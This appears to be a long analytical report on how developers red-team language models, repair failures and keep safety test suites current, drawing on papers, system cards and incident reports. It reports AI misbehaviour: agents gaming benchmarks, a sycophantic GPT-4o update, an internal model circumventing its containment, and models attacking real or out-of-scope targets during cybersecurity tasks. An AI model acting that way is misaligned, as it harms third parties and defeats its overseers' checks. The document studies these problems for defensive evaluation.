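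Three rounds may be too few to judge the method. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on a task unrelated to safety, in which a model decided whether a given sentence followed from a paragraph. Crowdworkers wrote 550 sentences per round about ten paragraphs, under three conditions: with no model to fool, with a fixed model to fool, and with a model to fool that was retrained after every round. The researchers then tested the resulting models on almost 1,000 sentences that experts had written about the same paragraphs without trying to fool any model.

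After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate. By the twentieth, the model trained on attacks against an updated model was ahead. It reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences. People scored 93.2%. If the researchers had stopped after three or four rounds, they would have concluded that attacking the model was a waste of effort. Wallace and colleagues think varied, difficult examples are hard to learn from in small numbers, but that a large set covers more of what the task requires.

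Twenty rounds made the model better at judging new sentences about the ten paragraphs, but apparently no better at the task in general. On two outside test sets about other subjects, the models from all three conditions did about as well as the model they had started from.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft applied the cycle to Phi-3, a family of chat models small enough that one of them runs on a phone. In each round of this "break-fix" cycle, staff prepared safety data, trained the model, ran benchmarks and passed the best candidates to an independent red team. They then used the red team's reports to write more training data and began again. The paper doesn't give the number of rounds.

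Microsoft measured the effect by running a set of the red team's prompts on the models before and after several rounds. On average, the models produced 75% less harmful content. But the red team's reports had shaped the training data, so this figure mostly shows that Microsoft fixed what its testers had found. The researchers also say that repeated rounds dealt with many more risks than a single round of training could, but they don't report the natural comparison, a model trained in a single round on the same amount of data.

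Another of Microsoft's tests suggests a smaller gain. In this test, GPT-4 simulates conversations and tries to get the model to break its rules. The Phi-3 models gave at least slightly harmful answers 11 to 12% of the time, compared with 15% for Phi-2, an earlier model that refused almost no harmful requests on a separate benchmark. The comparison is loose because Phi-2 is smaller and differs in other ways, but it fits the general pattern that a developer's gains shrink on prompts its red team didn't write.

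Haider and colleagues also measured needless refusals, using a public set of 250 harmless questions and 200 harmful ones. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful questions but also 66 of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79% of the harmful questions and 31 harmless ones. Haider and colleagues say that Meta's Llama 3 slightly outperformed Phi-3-medium, but this seems to understate the gap, since Llama 3 refused more of the harmful questions (81.5%) and only six harmless ones. They give no refusal figures for Phi-3 before the cycle, so readers can't tell how many of the needless refusals the cycle caused.

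When Microsoft's red team later tested Phi-3.5-MoE, a successor with better multilingual abilities, the model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks. But over several turns, testers could still get it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages they tried. Dinan and colleagues' classifier had also been weaker in conversations than on single messages.

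### From one observed attack to its variants

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how far a fix extends beyond the attack that prompted it. They assumed that a developer can't block every jailbreak in advance, but can notice a successful one and respond quickly. They gave five defences one or more successful examples of each of six published jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variants per strategy, and the defences learned from those. The best defence retrained a filter that checks each request before the chat model receives it.

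After the filter had learned from a single example of each strategy, new attacks using the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often. Attacks using altered versions of the strategies, which the filter had not trained on, succeeded 93.6% less often. Relative to each group's earlier success rate, about 16 times as many altered attacks still got through. A defence that matched patterns in the text also did well on the original strategies, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered ones than the filter did. A developer who retested only the original attacks might have underestimated the difference between the two defences.

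Much of the filter's improvement came from the variants. About 12% of attacks succeeded when the researchers trained it only on copies of the observed attacks, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. This supports the way developers use seeds, though the variants here were training data, not test cases.

Peng and colleagues did not test the filter on any attack strategy that was left entirely out of its training. The 93.6% therefore shows how well the filter handles variants of known attacks, but not new kinds of attack. The researchers also ran only one round of repair, so they did not observe how attackers would respond to it. They warn that attackers who knew how the defence worked might design attacks around it.

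The researchers adjusted the filter's threshold to keep its refusal rate roughly constant, and it refused only slightly more harmless requests from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. But they had trained the filter on harmless requests from the same collection, which they acknowledge probably helped. Harmless requests from another source would have been a fairer test.

### Letting a language model do the repairs

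Two projects from Anthropic's fellowship programme in 2026 automated the repairs. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) starts from a single example of bad behaviour. An agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task in many steps, proposes related categories of request and writes 20 harmful and 20 harmless examples for each. It leaves out of training about a tenth of the categories, chosen for being unlike the rest. It then retrains the faulty model repeatedly with different mixes of data, aiming for a failure rate below 5%.

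They tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, in Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. On categories the agent had kept out of training, the retrained model failed 5.3% of the time and wrongly held its ground on 1.1% of the harmless examples. On a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. That is about eight times its failure rate on the agent's own test, though the two tests score different things and aren't directly comparable. The agent wrote both the training categories and the held-out ones, which probably made its own test too easy.

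Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler method on jailbreaks. They generated ten times as many prompts as they needed and trained on the tenth that drew the worst answers. The model still failed on 19% of new prompts from the training categories and 12.7% of dissimilar ones. Training only on the worst failures was less effective than letting the agent choose a broader mix.

The same repair can be much harder on another model. Training Llama-3.1-8B with the settings that had worked for Qwen cut its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 46% to 12%. To avoid this, the agent used ordinary examples for 85% of the training data, but sycophancy then fell by only a little over two percentage points.

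Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported the largest of these experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and inventing facts, in open models with two to seven billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received the scores and tried again. The agents received scores for about 150 methods per failure.

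Each agent tried to raise its model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined these shares across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by fixing one narrow version of the problem. This mattered because when they let agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

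For each failure, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents, and the top method beat the original model on it in all ten cases. They also audited some of the best methods with Petri, which simulates new conversations, and the repaired models behaved better in almost all of the audits. These audits are especially useful because the researchers had used the hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to audit, but did not use Petri to choose anything. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

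However, the hidden benchmarks were fairly similar to the ones the agents optimised, because Chen and colleagues required each to test the same mechanism. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure, and they treated lying on instruction as a different problem. Their results show that a fix for one kind of failure can work on new examples of it, but not whether it would help with a failure nobody had listed. The agents, the auditor and the judge in the audits were also all Claude models, which may share blind spots.

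The repairs seem to have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores on an instruction-following test fell after the repairs for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the methods passed the researchers' check, which would reject a method only for a drop of about 11 to 13 points. But if the repairs had no effect, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The ten results use the same 200 prompts, so they aren't fully independent, but the decline is probably real. Maths scores also fell by 10 points for one failure and by 5 for another.

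A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and in ten it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted, and that was because of a lucky rerun. A developer's staff could make the same two mistakes unintentionally.

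For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 human safety researchers for ideas and tested those ideas on the same benchmarks. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. The humans submitted each idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of many noisy scores, so the comparison doesn't show that agents are better researchers. It is better evidence that repeated attempts help, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of the number of attempts from the effect of who made them.

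### How far the results carry over to frontier developers

The experiments generally found large gains on cases like those the researchers had found, and smaller or unmeasured gains further away.

| Experiment | Rounds | Compared with | Cases like those found | Less similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive-message classifier | 3, then 1 with conversations | Training on ordinary offensive messages | Attackers' successes fell from 4.56 to 1.6 out of 5 | Rose to 2.89 in conversations |
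| Paragraph reasoning | 20 | No model to fool, or an unchanging one | 26% fewer errors than with no model | No gain on other subjects |
| Phi-3 | Several | The models before the cycle | 75% less harmful content | No before-and-after test |
| Jailbreak filter | 1 | The original filter | Successful attacks down 99.6% | Down 93.6% on altered versions |
| Sycophancy repair by an agent | 1 example, many training attempts | The original model | 5.3% failures | 42% on an outside benchmark, down from 68% |
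| Automated researchers | Up to 48 hours of attempts | The original models | Improvement on all ten failures | Improvement on all ten hidden benchmarks |

Most of the models were small and failed often. Chen and colleagues chose models with plenty of room to improve, and excluded any benchmark on which the model already scored above 0.9. Frontier models fail far less often in ordinary use, and a 200-question benchmark couldn't detect an improvement on the tiny failure rates OpenAI estimates for its recent models. Retraining also damaged some small models badly, and larger ones may tolerate it better or worse.

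Chen and colleagues also tested a setting closer to a frontier developer's. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to write training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet had to address all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of them or increased needless refusals. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on the Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because Sonnet was optimising for these audits and this was the best of more than 50 attempts. The score also covers only the ten failures, and Anthropic trains its models against many others.

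The attackers were also limited. Peng and colleagues used strategies that were already public, and Dinan and colleagues gave their workers two tries at each message and points with no cash value. Someone who wants to misuse a frontier model can spend weeks on it and share what works. Chen and colleagues started with failures that already had public benchmarks, instead of using attackers to find them. Their goals for future research include a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Their experiment therefore provides strong evidence about repair but little about discovery.

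None of these experiments followed a fix through several released versions of a model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether their gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would normally do before its next release. The closest evidence comes from Wallace and colleagues, who used the sentences they had collected to train a different, newer model. The sentences written to fool the regularly updated model still gave the best results, but they reduced the newer model's errors by only about 16% compared with training on ordinary sentences, while the reduction was 26% for the model the workers had attacked. If safety findings behave the same way, a developer can reuse them to train its next model, but they will probably help it less than they helped the model that failed.

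## Experiments on how fixed suites go out of date, and on ways to renew them

Wallace and colleagues found that sentences written to fool one model were less helpful to a newer model. Test cases may lose value in the same way. Researchers can measure the loss by testing a model on both the existing cases and new ones written for it.

### Old and new attacks on the same model

In January 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a comparison of this kind. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* deals with prompt injection against agents that read emails, files and websites as they work.

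CAISI started from AgentDojo, a public test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates four settings, including an office and a bank. Each case pairs a user's legitimate task with an attacker's harmful one, and the agent fails if it completes the harmful one. CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. AgentDojo's strongest included attack succeeded against it only 11% of the time.

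CAISI's staff then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks using only a random part of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, where the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

The held-out tasks make it unlikely that the attackers had merely tuned their attacks to the test. But the study reports no similar effort against the older Sonnet, which might have done even worse, so the newer version may still have been safer. The old attacks accurately tested whether Anthropic had fixed the known weaknesses, but they were a very misleading measure of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

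CAISI also repeated five of the harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. Even an up-to-date suite will therefore understate the risk if it tries each case once and real attackers can easily try again. If every attack had a 57% chance on each attempt, practically all would have succeeded within 25, rather than 80%, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others.

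Google DeepMind covered hidden instructions in a separate report, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The mixed results for Gemini 2.0 Flash described earlier fit CAISI's finding that progress on known attacks may not carry over to others. Nasr and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

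In all these tests an opponent looks for whatever the suite leaves out. A fixed suite may miss less when failures happen without an attacker. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 with about 600 fixed starting instructions, running each three times. It then let the auditing models choose their own directions. In each of 30 rounds, ten auditors worked in parallel and pooled their findings in a file, which a model used to propose ten new lines of investigation. The auditors found some failures that Anthropic had not seen before, but nothing that contradicted the main results. This is reassuring, but the search was not independent, because the auditors began from the fixed audit's findings.

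### A competition whose winning entries became a benchmark

A public competition can collect many more attacks than the small team behind CAISI's new ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as handling medical records. The agents ran on 22 models, whose names the participants didn't know. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

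Gray Swan turned the successful attacks into a fixed set called the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. It first used a stricter language-model grader to discard doubtful successes, then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of model and job, which kept attacks on the weakest models from making up most of the set. This allows at most 4,840 attacks (44 × 22 × 5). The finished set has 4,700, so nearly every combination must have had at least five successes.

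The attacks did best against the models they were written for, which is the selection effect again, and models from one developer tended to share weaknesses. But many attacks also worked on other models, including two that had not been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Across the 19 models that Zou and colleagues tested, a single attempt made the model break the rules in 20 to 60% of the jobs, and with 10 to 100 attempts most models failed in nearly all of them. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also transferred best to the others. A developer that can keep only a few cases should therefore probably prefer those that worked on its most robust model, though such a set will make that model look worse than its rivals.

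By that November, Claude Opus 4.5 was doing much better. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, while some rivals failed as much as 92% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed over 99% of the time. The 63% figure means that some jobs resisted almost everything in the set, and Anthropic would probably have learned little about those jobs from more attempts with the same attacks.

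In 2026 Anthropic retired the ART benchmark, which had lasted about a year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the benchmark barely distinguished one model from the next. Gray Swan had planned to renew ART through later competitions, and Anthropic's replacement came from one of these. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 deduplicated attacks, chosen because they worked on many of the models in the competition.

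The replacement helps show whether Claude had become more robust or had only learned the old attacks. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the attacks were new, Claude's lead suggests that much of the progress on ART was real. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, so the comparison probably doesn't favour them in that respect. It also warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is not comparable, because participants had attacked that model to produce the cases.

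For Claude, though, the new set is already nearly saturated. A single attempt succeeds against Opus 5 only 0.2% of the time. The set still separates other developers' models well, with attack success rates of 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts against the smaller GPT-5.6 models.

### Regenerating cases with current attack tools

A competition takes weeks and costs money; Gray Swan's had $171,800 in prizes. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheaper method, developed at Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University. The method uses published attack programs to write a large pool of prompts, keeps the best as a fixed suite, and repeats the process whenever the suite goes out of date.

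The method starts with seeds, here 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Attack programs rewrite each request in many ways while working against four small open models, called development models. The researchers then try every prompt in the pool on all four models, and a grader counts how many give a harmful answer, so each prompt scores from zero to four. The simplest selection rule keeps the 500 highest-scoring prompts. Another rule goes through the original requests in turn and takes the best remaining prompt for each, so no request drops out. A third takes one prompt per request and fills the remaining places by score alone.

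The researchers tested the suites on models that were not used to build them. They measured how often the prompts drew harmful answers and how many pairs of models each suite distinguished. They counted a pair as distinguished if the 95% confidence intervals of the two models' scores did not overlap. Ten models make 45 pairs.

| Prompts in the suite | Harmful answers | Pairs told apart | Original requests covered |
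|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, unaltered | 18.4% | 34 of 45 | 100% |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 39 of 45 | 95% |
| Highest scores | 81.8% | 32 of 45 | 77.5% |
| Best for each request in turn | 73.3% | 38 of 45 | 100% |
| One per request, then highest scores | 80.3% | 34 of 45 | 100% |

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues emphasise the rise from 18.4% to 81.8%, which shows that attacks selected on small open models work on larger and newer ones, including commercial models. For a regression test, however, the number of pairs of models it distinguishes matters more, and by that measure the suite with the highest scores did worse than both HarmBench and a random draw from the same pool. When nearly every prompt works on nearly every model, the scores bunch together as they do on a saturated test, but at the opposite end of the scale. A developer that wants to compare successive models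 should take the best prompt for each request, or even choose prompts at random.

The researchers also rebuilt the suite without using any of the original 500 prompts, to check whether it would rank ten models in the same way. The rank correlation was 0.822, which means the two suites ordered 4 of the 45 pairs of models differently. This is good agreement for models as varied as these. But a developer mostly compares a model with its immediate predecessor, and models that similar are the most likely to swap places when the prompts change.

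The selection effect was small in this experiment. When the researchers removed all models of one family from the development group and rebuilt the suite, the scores of other models in that family changed by less than two percentage points. This may be because a prompt had to work on several models to be selected, whereas a human tester usually reports what worked on one.

Regeneration takes little human work or computing. The attack programs, which use the most computing, run only when the researchers build the suite, not each time they test a model. But each new suite reuses the same 200 seed requests, so any kind of harm missing from them will be missing from every later edition. The prompts are all in English, and none of them checks for needless refusals. The attack programs are public, so a developer can train its model against them. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues stress that the method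 doesn't replace red teaming.

Rewording also doesn't help a test whose setting is out of date. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which tested a model on its own and ignored how people would use it. The paper also argues that training against single-message attacks does little for long conversations. CAISI had to go beyond rewording when it updated AgentDojo. It added three kinds of harm that the framework lacked, including the theft of all of a user's files, and often got the agent to comply. Adding these and repairing faults in the original cases took its staff several days.

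### Private cases and adaptive attackers

Gray Swan meant to keep its benchmark private so that developers couldn't train on the cases. But testing a commercial model usually means sending every prompt to the developer's servers, so an outside tester can't fully hide its cases. Unless the developer agrees not to keep them, the cases are private only until their first use. A tester could divide its private cases into batches and use a new batch for each release, repeating one earlier batch as a check. If the model does much better on the repeated batch than on the new one, the developer may have trained on it, or the new batch may simply be harder. Rerunning an older model on both batches would show whether the new one is harder.

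Keeping a suite private doesn't help against attacks that nobody had thought of when it was written. To test for these, developers use attackers that adapt to the model. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.5 system card that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and reported results from Shade, an adaptive tool made by Gray Swan. Given 200 attempts in coding tasks, Shade succeeded against Opus 4.5 10% of the time and against Sonnet 4.5 70% of the time, with both models using extended thinking. Because the tool was the same for both, the improvement is fairly clear.

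Adaptive tests become saturated too. When Opus 4.5 operated a computer with extended thinking, none of Shade's attacks succeeded in 200 attempts, and Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. A few months later, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Opus 4.6 may have been less robust, the attacker may have improved, or both.

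The computer-use test also seems to be very small. Its published results after 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth (28.6% is 4 of 14, 78.6% is 11 of 14 and 85.7% is 12 of 14). If it has 14 scenarios, Opus 4.5's perfect result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 19%. Adaptive testing is more realistic, but it yields few independent cases because each scenario takes up to 200 attempts by an attacker that itself needs computing.

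### Changing editions without losing the comparison

A developer eventually has to replace its suite, and the new scores won't be comparable with the old. When statisticians update the basket of goods in a price index, they usually price both baskets for one period and link the two series. A developer can do much the same by running the old and new editions on at least two models before retiring the old edition.

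Suppose the current model fails 2% of the old edition and 8% of the new one, while its successor fails 1% and 5%. Both editions show an improvement, and the models fail the new one four to five times as often. If the editions disagree about which model is better, the developer should read the cases before retiring anything, because the old edition may be detecting a regression that the new one can't.

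Using only one model to link the editions is risky. GPT-5.6 Sol has been tested on two of Gray Swan's sets of attacks. Its failure rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% on the set in Anthropic's Opus 5 card and 27.0% on the larger set in OpenAI's Astra card. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on the larger set was 8.5%. If the two sets differed by the same proportion for every model, Astra's rate on Anthropic's set would be about 6.3%, between Opus 5 and Muse Spark. But one model isn't enough to check that assumption, and the two tests may have handled safeguards differently. Results for a second model on both sets would show whether the proportion holds.

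The selection effect can also bias the link if testers built the new edition from the failures of only one of the two models. Drawing cases from the failures of both reduces this bias.

Anthropic already does part of this. When it changes a test, it usually runs some older Claude models on the new version and notes that their scores may differ from those in earlier cards. For Opus 5, it made its simulated influence operations more demanding, kept the two original scenarios, and ran four models on the new version. It didn't publish scores from the old version alongside the new ones, so outsiders can compare the four models with each other but can't relate their scores to earlier results.

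A test of whether Claude refuses harmful tasks when operating a computer shows the effect of this. In the card for Opus 4.5, the model refused 88.4% of the test's 112 cases. In the card for Opus 5, Opus 4.8 refused only 81.7% on a test of the same size covering the same three subjects. Anthropic states only that the set had not changed since Sonnet 5, and its scores for Opus models now average results with and without extended thinking. Opus 4.8 may have been worse than Opus 4.5 at refusing such tasks, or Anthropic may have changed the cases or the method. Including Opus 4.5 in the later table would have shown whether Opus 4.8 was worse.

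### Which cases to retire, and which to keep

A saturated test can still catch a regression, as OpenAI's connector test did with GPT-5.5. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it reported that the model was highly resistant to harmful system prompts, which "no longer appears to represent a significant avenue for misuse". In 2026, the card for Claude Sonnet 5 listed a few minor regressions from Sonnet 4.6, including greater susceptibility to harmful system prompts. The change was small, and the Sonnet models are from a different line than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic would have missed the regression if it had stopped testing for the problem when it seemed solved.

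Some regressions are more serious. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in June 2026, were among Anthropic's strongest models, but the company reported that they had become worse in some respects at responding to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It addressed most of this by changing the system prompt on its own website and said it was working on the rest in training.

A small archive of old cases can catch large regressions. If a failure returns at a rate of 10%, 30 independent cases have a 96% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.9³⁰). A developer could therefore keep 30 cases for each of 50 retired categories and run all 1,500 on every release candidate. The 30 cases should come from different seeds. The archive would miss most small regressions, because catching a 1% failure rate as reliably takes about 300 cases. It would also produce a few chance failures, so the developer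 should rerun a category with more cases before treating it as a regression. The developer should leave the archive's pass rate out of any overall safety score, because the score would otherwise rise each time a problem was fixed and archived. The score should use recent cases and attackers that adapt to the model.

Age alone is a poor reason to retire a test. Anthropic still reports results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2021. Half of its questions don't give enough information to answer, and the right response is to say so. Opus 5 got 100% of these right, and the three other models in its system card got at least 98.6%. The other half include the missing information, and on these Opus 5 got 81.6% right and Opus 4.8 got 72.1%, since the models sometimes declined to give a correct answer that matched a stereotype. After five years,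 the first half is saturated but the second still distinguishes models, so a developer that looked only at a combined score could have retired both.

Anthropic and OpenAI explain in their cards why they dropped whole tests, but say little about how they choose individual cases. The evidence supports a few rules for choosing them. A case with a wrong answer key should be corrected or removed at once, and the old models rescored. A case that every recent model passes on repeated runs can move to the archive. Near-duplicates can be removed, as Gray Swan's were when Anthropic's new benchmark was built. The harm a failure would do should also count. CAISI found that its most elaborate harmful tasks succeeded less often than simple ones, but argued that a low success rate is no reason to ignore an attack that could steal a user's files.

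The developer should make these decisions before it sees the new model's results, to avoid doubts like those about OpenAI's two monitoring tests. It also helps to release repaired versions openly when the cases aren't dangerous, as CAISI did with its changes to AgentDojo, so that outsiders can run both versions and see how much the repairs changed the scores.

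## Checks against real use: incidents and replayed conversations

Competitions, regenerated prompts and adaptive attackers all depend on guesses about where a model will fail. Once a model is in use, its developer can check those guesses by investigating why tests missed a problem and by comparing expected failure rates with actual ones. OpenAI has published the most on both kinds of check.

### A failure that testers sensed and no test measured

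On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. Results on the fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and no pre-release evaluation measured sycophancy. A small group of users given the new version also seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who chatted with the model before launch said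 it felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed the experts' unease against the good results, launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a check against real use, but its result was misleading. One change in the update was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial relied partly on the same ratings. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval, even if it earns that approval by flattery. The staff had also tested the changes one at a time, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

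The testers were right, but they had little that the company could turn into a test. Unlike the tester in the voting story, who could hand over a prompt, a reply and the correct date, they had an impression, with no category to file it under and no earlier score to compare it with. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promised to block launches over such problems even when the only evidence was qualitative.

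Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the episode with OpenAI's public promise of rigorous measurement and concludes that the company released the update prematurely. The criticism seems fair, because OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not built a test for it.

Emotional reliance followed a similar path more slowly. In May 2025 OpenAI had researchers studying whether people become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT, but their work wasn't part of the release checks. By the time of GPT-5.4, in March 2026, OpenAI tracked emotional reliance as a category, covering replies that encourage harmful dependency or present the assistant as a substitute for other people. Tracking didn't prevent an increase in these replies, but it let OpenAI detect the increase. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the rate rose from 12.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to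 32.1 for GPT-5.4, which is still rare.

### Tests written after a pause

In 2026 some OpenAI employees had access to an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During its tasks, the model sometimes got around the restrictions meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that the existing pre-release evaluations had missed these failures. Earlier models had tended to give up at such barriers, so a suite built from their failures would probably not have tested what a more persistent model would do.

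OpenAI paused access and wrote adversarial evaluations based on the failures it had observed. It also trained the model to remember its instructions through long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it. It then restored limited access, and reports that better results on the evaluations led to safer behaviour in production.

If that is right, it is the most important claim any developer has made for the cycle, because it links a better score on a suite to fewer failures in use. But OpenAI gives no figures for the scores or the failures. It also changed training and monitoring at about the same time, and employees using the model may have become more careful about what they asked it to do. Better evidence would include, for each of a series of versions, the score on the new evaluations and the rate of unwanted actions in real work, counted the same way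 before and after the fixes.

OpenAI ran one small regression test of its new safeguards by replaying a few of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. The test mostly covers the monitor, using the cases that prompted OpenAI to build it. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same action in a replay.

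When it published this account in July, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. The Hugging Face break-in happened the same month. OpenAI's statement covered internal use of one model, so the break-in doesn't refute it. But a developer can evidently fix a weakness in one setting while a similar failure is happening in another.

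### Two incident-derived tests that disagree

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own that summer. It ran several models on the same cybersecurity challenge, 122 times in total, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers (filters meant to prevent misuse) switched off.

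*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a simulation of similar behaviour, whose results AISI published on 28 September. The researchers looked for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the victims rely on. GPT-5.5 never completed one against a target outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra, also without its classifiers, 29.2% of the time. The two percentages would fit 3 and 14 runs out of 48. If those are the real counts, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

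The simulation probably grew out of the summer incident. AISI published a follow-up in October on why Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in that incident, so the simulation tests for the same behaviour. The conditions are also similar. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the models faced hard cybersecurity challenges on which earlier attempts had failed, and that internet access seemed to be available by accident. AISI also concluded that information from earlier incidents is valuable for assessing models, but that remark covers incidents in general, so the link is still an inference. If it is correct, the selection effect can't easily explain Astra's result, because most of the original failures came from another company's model.

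Astra's result is surprising because, in the test that OpenAI built from the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. The two models therefore rank in opposite orders on two tests that probably both derive from incidents in the same summer. OpenAI's forbidden targets were two services planted in the infrastructure around the task, while AISI's were simulated outside software projects and their developers. A company that had run only OpenAI's test might have concluded that Astra had learned to stay within its limits generally.

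Grading AISI's runs also involves some judgement. Astra asked for permission before many of its attacks, which the older models never did. An automated reply left the decision to Astra, which sometimes treated this as approval. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally carried out complete attacks. The ambiguity in the original instructions may account for some of the 29.2%, but not for all of Astra's attacks.

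Socket also reports that Astra received fewer flags for misaligned behaviour overall but more for searching for credentials. As with Kaplan's overall score, the total did not show a change in one kind of behaviour.

AISI named simulation awareness as the main limit on its results, since a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently. It also said that finding failures no earlier model has shown is an "urgent and open technical question". Incident-derived tests can't find such failures, because they can only be written after an incident has happened.

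### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is meant to reveal a new model's failures in ordinary conversations before users encounter them. OpenAI reported an early version in its system cards as Representative Prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in five steps.

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. For each, they pick a message from the user, keep everything up to that point and delete the rest.
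2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
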